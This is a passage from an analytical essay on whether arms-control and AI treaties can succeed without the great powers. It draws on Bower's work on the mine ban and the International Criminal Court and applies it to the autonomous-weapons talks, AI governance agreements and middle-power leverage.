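Bower considers three explanations for the difference between the two treaties. First, the Court's subject is more complex, because the mine ban prohibits one weapon while the Rome Statute covers dozens of offences and requires larger changes in what states do. Bower does not think complexity alone can explain the difference. Second, the Court limits states' sovereignty more, and Bower calls it "a more fundamental challenge to foundational tenets of statehood". Third, the Court depends more on powerful states. Both treaties rely on governments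 and campaigners to monitor conduct. Members of the mine ban can clear minefields without American or Chinese help, but the Court needs states to fund it, provide evidence and arrest suspects.

Events since 2017 suggest that complexity matters least. The Statute was just as complex when Washington let the Darfur case through as when it imposed sanctions over Afghanistan and Gaza. The difference was whose citizens faced trial, which points to sovereignty. Dependence on powerful states instead explains why their opposition does so much harm. Canada can destroy its mines even if the United States keeps its own, but the United States can disrupt the court, which 125 other states support, by closing bank accounts and ending software contracts.

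### Would great-power support have helped?

Bower judges that going ahead without the great powers did no net harm to either cause. That judgement depends on what concessions their support would have required. In Rome, the American delegation wanted the Court to need the consent of a suspect's own state. Under that rule, neither Putin nor Netanyahu would face a warrant. Concessions would not have guaranteed American membership either. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed-mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to meet American objections, but the United States still has not joined.

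The best evidence on the other side is the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Security Council created in 1993. It eventually accounted for all 161 people it had indicted, a record the Court has not come close to matching, partly because NATO troops made arrests and Washington made aid to Serbia conditional on cooperation. But the tribunal existed only because no permanent member vetoed it, and the Council could not agree to refer Syria's crimes to any court.

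Bower's judgement therefore holds up well as a verdict on the 1998 choice between a broad court with weak enforcement and a narrow one with stronger backing. It is weaker as a forecast, because great powers can also act against a court they have not joined. If the sanctions take full effect in April 2027 and the Court can no longer pay its staff or protect its witnesses, the lack of American consent will have harmed the cause far more than it had when Bower wrote.

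## Autonomous weapons and AI agreements without the United States or China

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in the CCW, the forum that supporters of the mine ban left in 1996. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that supporters of a treaty and of voluntary guidelines could work on the same text. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September the 128 countries in the talks agreed on a text defining the weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports.

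On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China did not vote against the resolution. It had abstained on a similar one in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and considers the CCW the best forum. As with mines, China supports the aim but puts off a binding commitment. Since the CCW decides by consensus, China can block a treaty there for as long as it judges the conditions immature.

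Support has barely changed in two years. The UN General Assembly passed the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and its successor, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted for the 2024 text, which only set up discussions, and against the 2026 text, which asked for negotiations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine, all neighbours of Russia, abstained in 2024, so they had doubts about new weapons law well before they left or suspended the mine ban.

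The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. After a night of talks, members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

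In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that negotiators dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. Rauf also said that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both American and Russian opposition.

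### Whether to leave the CCW

*An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes a detailed case for moving negotiations out of the CCW. It proposes that willing states either negotiate on their own, as states did on mines, or work through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty text. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to take one of these routes if the CCW stays blocked. Whether they do will depend on the talks in 2027 and 2028. No government has yet invited others to a separate negotiation with a deadline, as Canada did on mines.

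During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is a large base, but some of the 98 may want a treaty only if the main military powers join it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed his appeal for binding rules to the CCW. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has also called for a binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

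The United States and Russia object to binding rules in any forum and prefer voluntary guidelines. China objects instead to changing the forum. The best argument for staying in the CCW is that it includes the states with the most advanced weapons, whereas a separate treaty might mainly bind governments with little to give up. But the CCW has not adopted a protocol since 2003. Before the conference, Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

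### Bower's mechanism applied to autonomous weapons

A separate treaty would influence the United States, Russia or China only if something like Bower's mechanism worked on them. Bower has not applied the mechanism to such a treaty, so any claim that it would work has to be inferred from the land mine case.

The treaty would build on existing law. The great powers already accept a duty to spare civilians, and the draft of the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive also required these weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics could ask American officials how a given system meets that standard.

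But the same principle can support the other side. An autonomous weapon's ability to distinguish a soldier from a child depends on its sensors, software and surroundings, and may improve, whereas better engineering does little to make a mine less indiscriminate. TechInformed reports that Russia's representative used this argument in 2023, saying that such weapons could be more effective than a human operator and reduce errors. Campaigners can reply that current systems are unreliable, but their case then depends on how well the weapons perform, and opponents can claim that they perform well enough.

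Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer anticipated much of this difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), which compares the campaign with earlier successful ones against blinding lasers, mines and cluster munitions. They concluded that copying the earlier strategy was unlikely to work, because autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have. They advised campaigners to seek a positive duty to keep humans in control, and to argue less from indiscriminate harm and more from human dignity, the argument being that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

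An objection based on dignity would still apply if the weapons became more accurate. But the great powers have accepted no comparable rules about the dignity of a combatant whom a machine selects as a target, so there would be fewer existing commitments to use for entrapment. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. These rules are more practical than a total ban, but they make it easier for a state outside the treaty to claim that its systems are permitted.

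Definitions create a similar opening. Naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles have been in service for decades, and few governments want to ban them. In a 2018 paper to the CCW, China said the talks should cover weapons that would be impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect and able to learn on their own in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving up anything useful. The definition agreed in September 2026 may narrow this opening, but it does not settle which weapons to prohibit.

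Violations would also be much harder to prove. Researchers can identify a mine from its fragments and often trace its maker. But a drone that chooses its own target can be physically identical to one under a pilot's control, and the only evidence may be in software that the army can change overnight. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters. Specialists could not establish whether the drones had picked their targets themselves. If outsiders cannot tell when a state breaks a rule, they cannot easily press it to explain itself, and they learn very little from its denials.

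Autonomous weapons probably differ most from mines in their military value. The American armed forces had little need for mines before 2014, whereas Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation", as Deen notes. Most drones in Ukraine have had human pilots, so his remark does not by itself show that autonomy is indispensable. But remotely piloted drones, the obvious substitute for autonomous ones, can fail when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, while software can complete the attack without it. Small concessions like those through which the United States moved away from mines would mean giving up useful military capability from the start.

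Military practice may even create a norm that competes with a treaty's. Ingvild Bode, in *Practice-based and public-deliberative normativity* (2023), argues that decades of designing and operating air defence systems have already made a reduced human role seem normal, without any public debate. If Bode is right, a new treaty would have to overturn an existing understanding among armed forces. The mine ban also overturned such an understanding, but for a weapon whose military importance was falling.

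### How the United States resisted rules on space weapons

In *Contesting the Heavens*, Bower and Jeffrey Lantis (2024) describe American policy on space weapons as "antipreneurship", which means defending existing arrangements against people who promote new norms. The United States opposed new restrictions before anyone could write them into a treaty. This complicates the idea of entrapment, because governments can also plan their opposition and contest a norm early.

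In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty to ban weapons in orbit. American officials objected that nobody could verify it and that it ignored missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Both objections had merit, and China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile the year before. In April 2022 the United States made a narrower, voluntary commitment not to conduct destructive tests of these missiles. That December, 155 states endorsed the idea in the UN General Assembly, while Russia and China voted against it.

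American policy on autonomous weapons has been similar, although Bower and Lantis do not draw the parallel. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty states endorsed. In the CCW, American diplomats still prefer guidelines. Voluntary measures like these can limit real dangers, and the pledge on missile tests probably discouraged an especially harmful practice. They also give a government an answer when critics ask what it is doing about the problem. A treaty coalition would therefore have to show that the voluntary rules fail to prevent a particular harm.

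### Agreements on AI in general

Outside weapons law, the closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to keep their uses of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but China has not. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, and signing alone does not bind a government to its rules.

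The Convention is a poor test of a treaty without the great powers, partly because American negotiators helped to shape it. It does not cover national defence, largely exempts research on systems not yet in use, and lets each member choose how to meet its obligations regarding private companies. In 2024 the United States participated broadly in a treaty with shallow obligations, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

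The 2026 declaration on military AI has a smaller membership and no legal force. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, but the United States and China did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to fear of losing a technological lead and reluctance to write rules with China. That is the newsletter's interpretation, but it fits the American vote against negotiations in October. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit in 2024, so support from other countries fell too.

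Governments are more divided over civilian AI than over weapons. On 25 November 2026, another General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union both objected. European governments would be natural leaders of a treaty without the United States and China, so their objection suggests that the treaty's members would first have to agree on who should run the governance system.

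### When one developer outside the agreement creates most of the risk

Each state that gives up mines prevents some future casualties, even if Russia keeps laying its own. Much harm from AI is cumulative in the same way. A country that stops its police from using a biased system protects its own residents whatever other countries do. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also reduce harm state by state, though their restraint might put members at a disadvantage in a war against a non-member.

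The most severe risks from advanced AI, such as a system that escapes human control, have a different structure. Suppose that each developer has some independent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is one developer's chance. Take invented numbers, with one large developer outside the treaty at 10 percent and ten members at 0.5 percent each. The total risk is about 14.4 percent. If all ten members cut their risk to zero, it falls only to 10 percent. If the outside developer halves its own risk and the members change nothing, it falls to about 9.6 percent.

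In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global goods that depend on everyone's combined effort from those that depend on the least cooperative participant. Smallpox eradication was of the second kind, because one country with the disease could reinfect the rest. Applying the distinction to Bower's argument is a further inference, but it matters because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. Bower can count the mine treaty's success among its members as well as non-parties' movement toward its norms. But an AI treaty that succeeded among its members would do little about the gravest risks unless it also changed what happened in the United States and China.

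Supporters of middle-power action reply that members of an agreement can put pressure on developers they do not govern. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Alex Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition that would ban AI far more capable than humans and try to stop others from building it. Members would restrict trade in the inputs for AI, impose harsher sanctions on states that continued, and treat a determined attempt to build such AI as grounds for self-defence. The coalition could start without the great powers and become harder to defy as it grew.

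*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), an earlier plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes how the market pressure could work, though not specifically for middle powers. An international body would certify countries whose oversight met its standards. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

Middle powers have some of this leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea produces much of the memory they need. Most AI companies would be reluctant to leave the European market because of its size. A coalition could also deny a dangerous project legitimacy, for example by giving the project's critics inside the United States an agreed international standard to cite.

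However, only legitimacy works through Bower's mechanism. Trade restrictions are material penalties, the kind Downs and colleagues thought deep cooperation required. They also risk retaliation. The Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military protection, ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington could sanction members, as it has the International Criminal Court. Export controls work slowly against a developer that already has its chips, and import bans do little against one that uses its best model internally. The proposal is strongest if several major suppliers act together before dangerous systems exist.

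Delay is another problem. The United States took seventeen years to promise to follow most of the mine ban. A similar delay could be too long for a technology that changes within months.

### The route through Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would apply directly to the governments with authority over most leading AI developers. In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the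 talks included this commitment.

These statements come from the right governments but contain very little that anyone could check. They do not explain what human control requires, which systems it covers or how either side would detect a breach. An earlier commitment had the same weakness. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a year later, under Trump, the United States opposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A government can support human control in principle and still reject a particular text, but the vote shows that the principle had committed the United States to very little.

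The two routes could still help each other. On Bower's theory, when a government publicly endorses human control, critics can hold it to that principle. A middle-power treaty could turn the principle into a precise rule, much as the mine ban did with the duty to spare civilians. Members could specify, for example, that a person must approve each attack on a human target or be able to shut down an advanced model during training. American officials would then have to explain why their systems fell short. This is an inference from Bower's work on mines, and the pressure would fail if Washington abandoned the principle, as it did with the Court. So far, Washington and Beijing have agreed only on the general phrase "human control", which each can define to fit the systems it already has.
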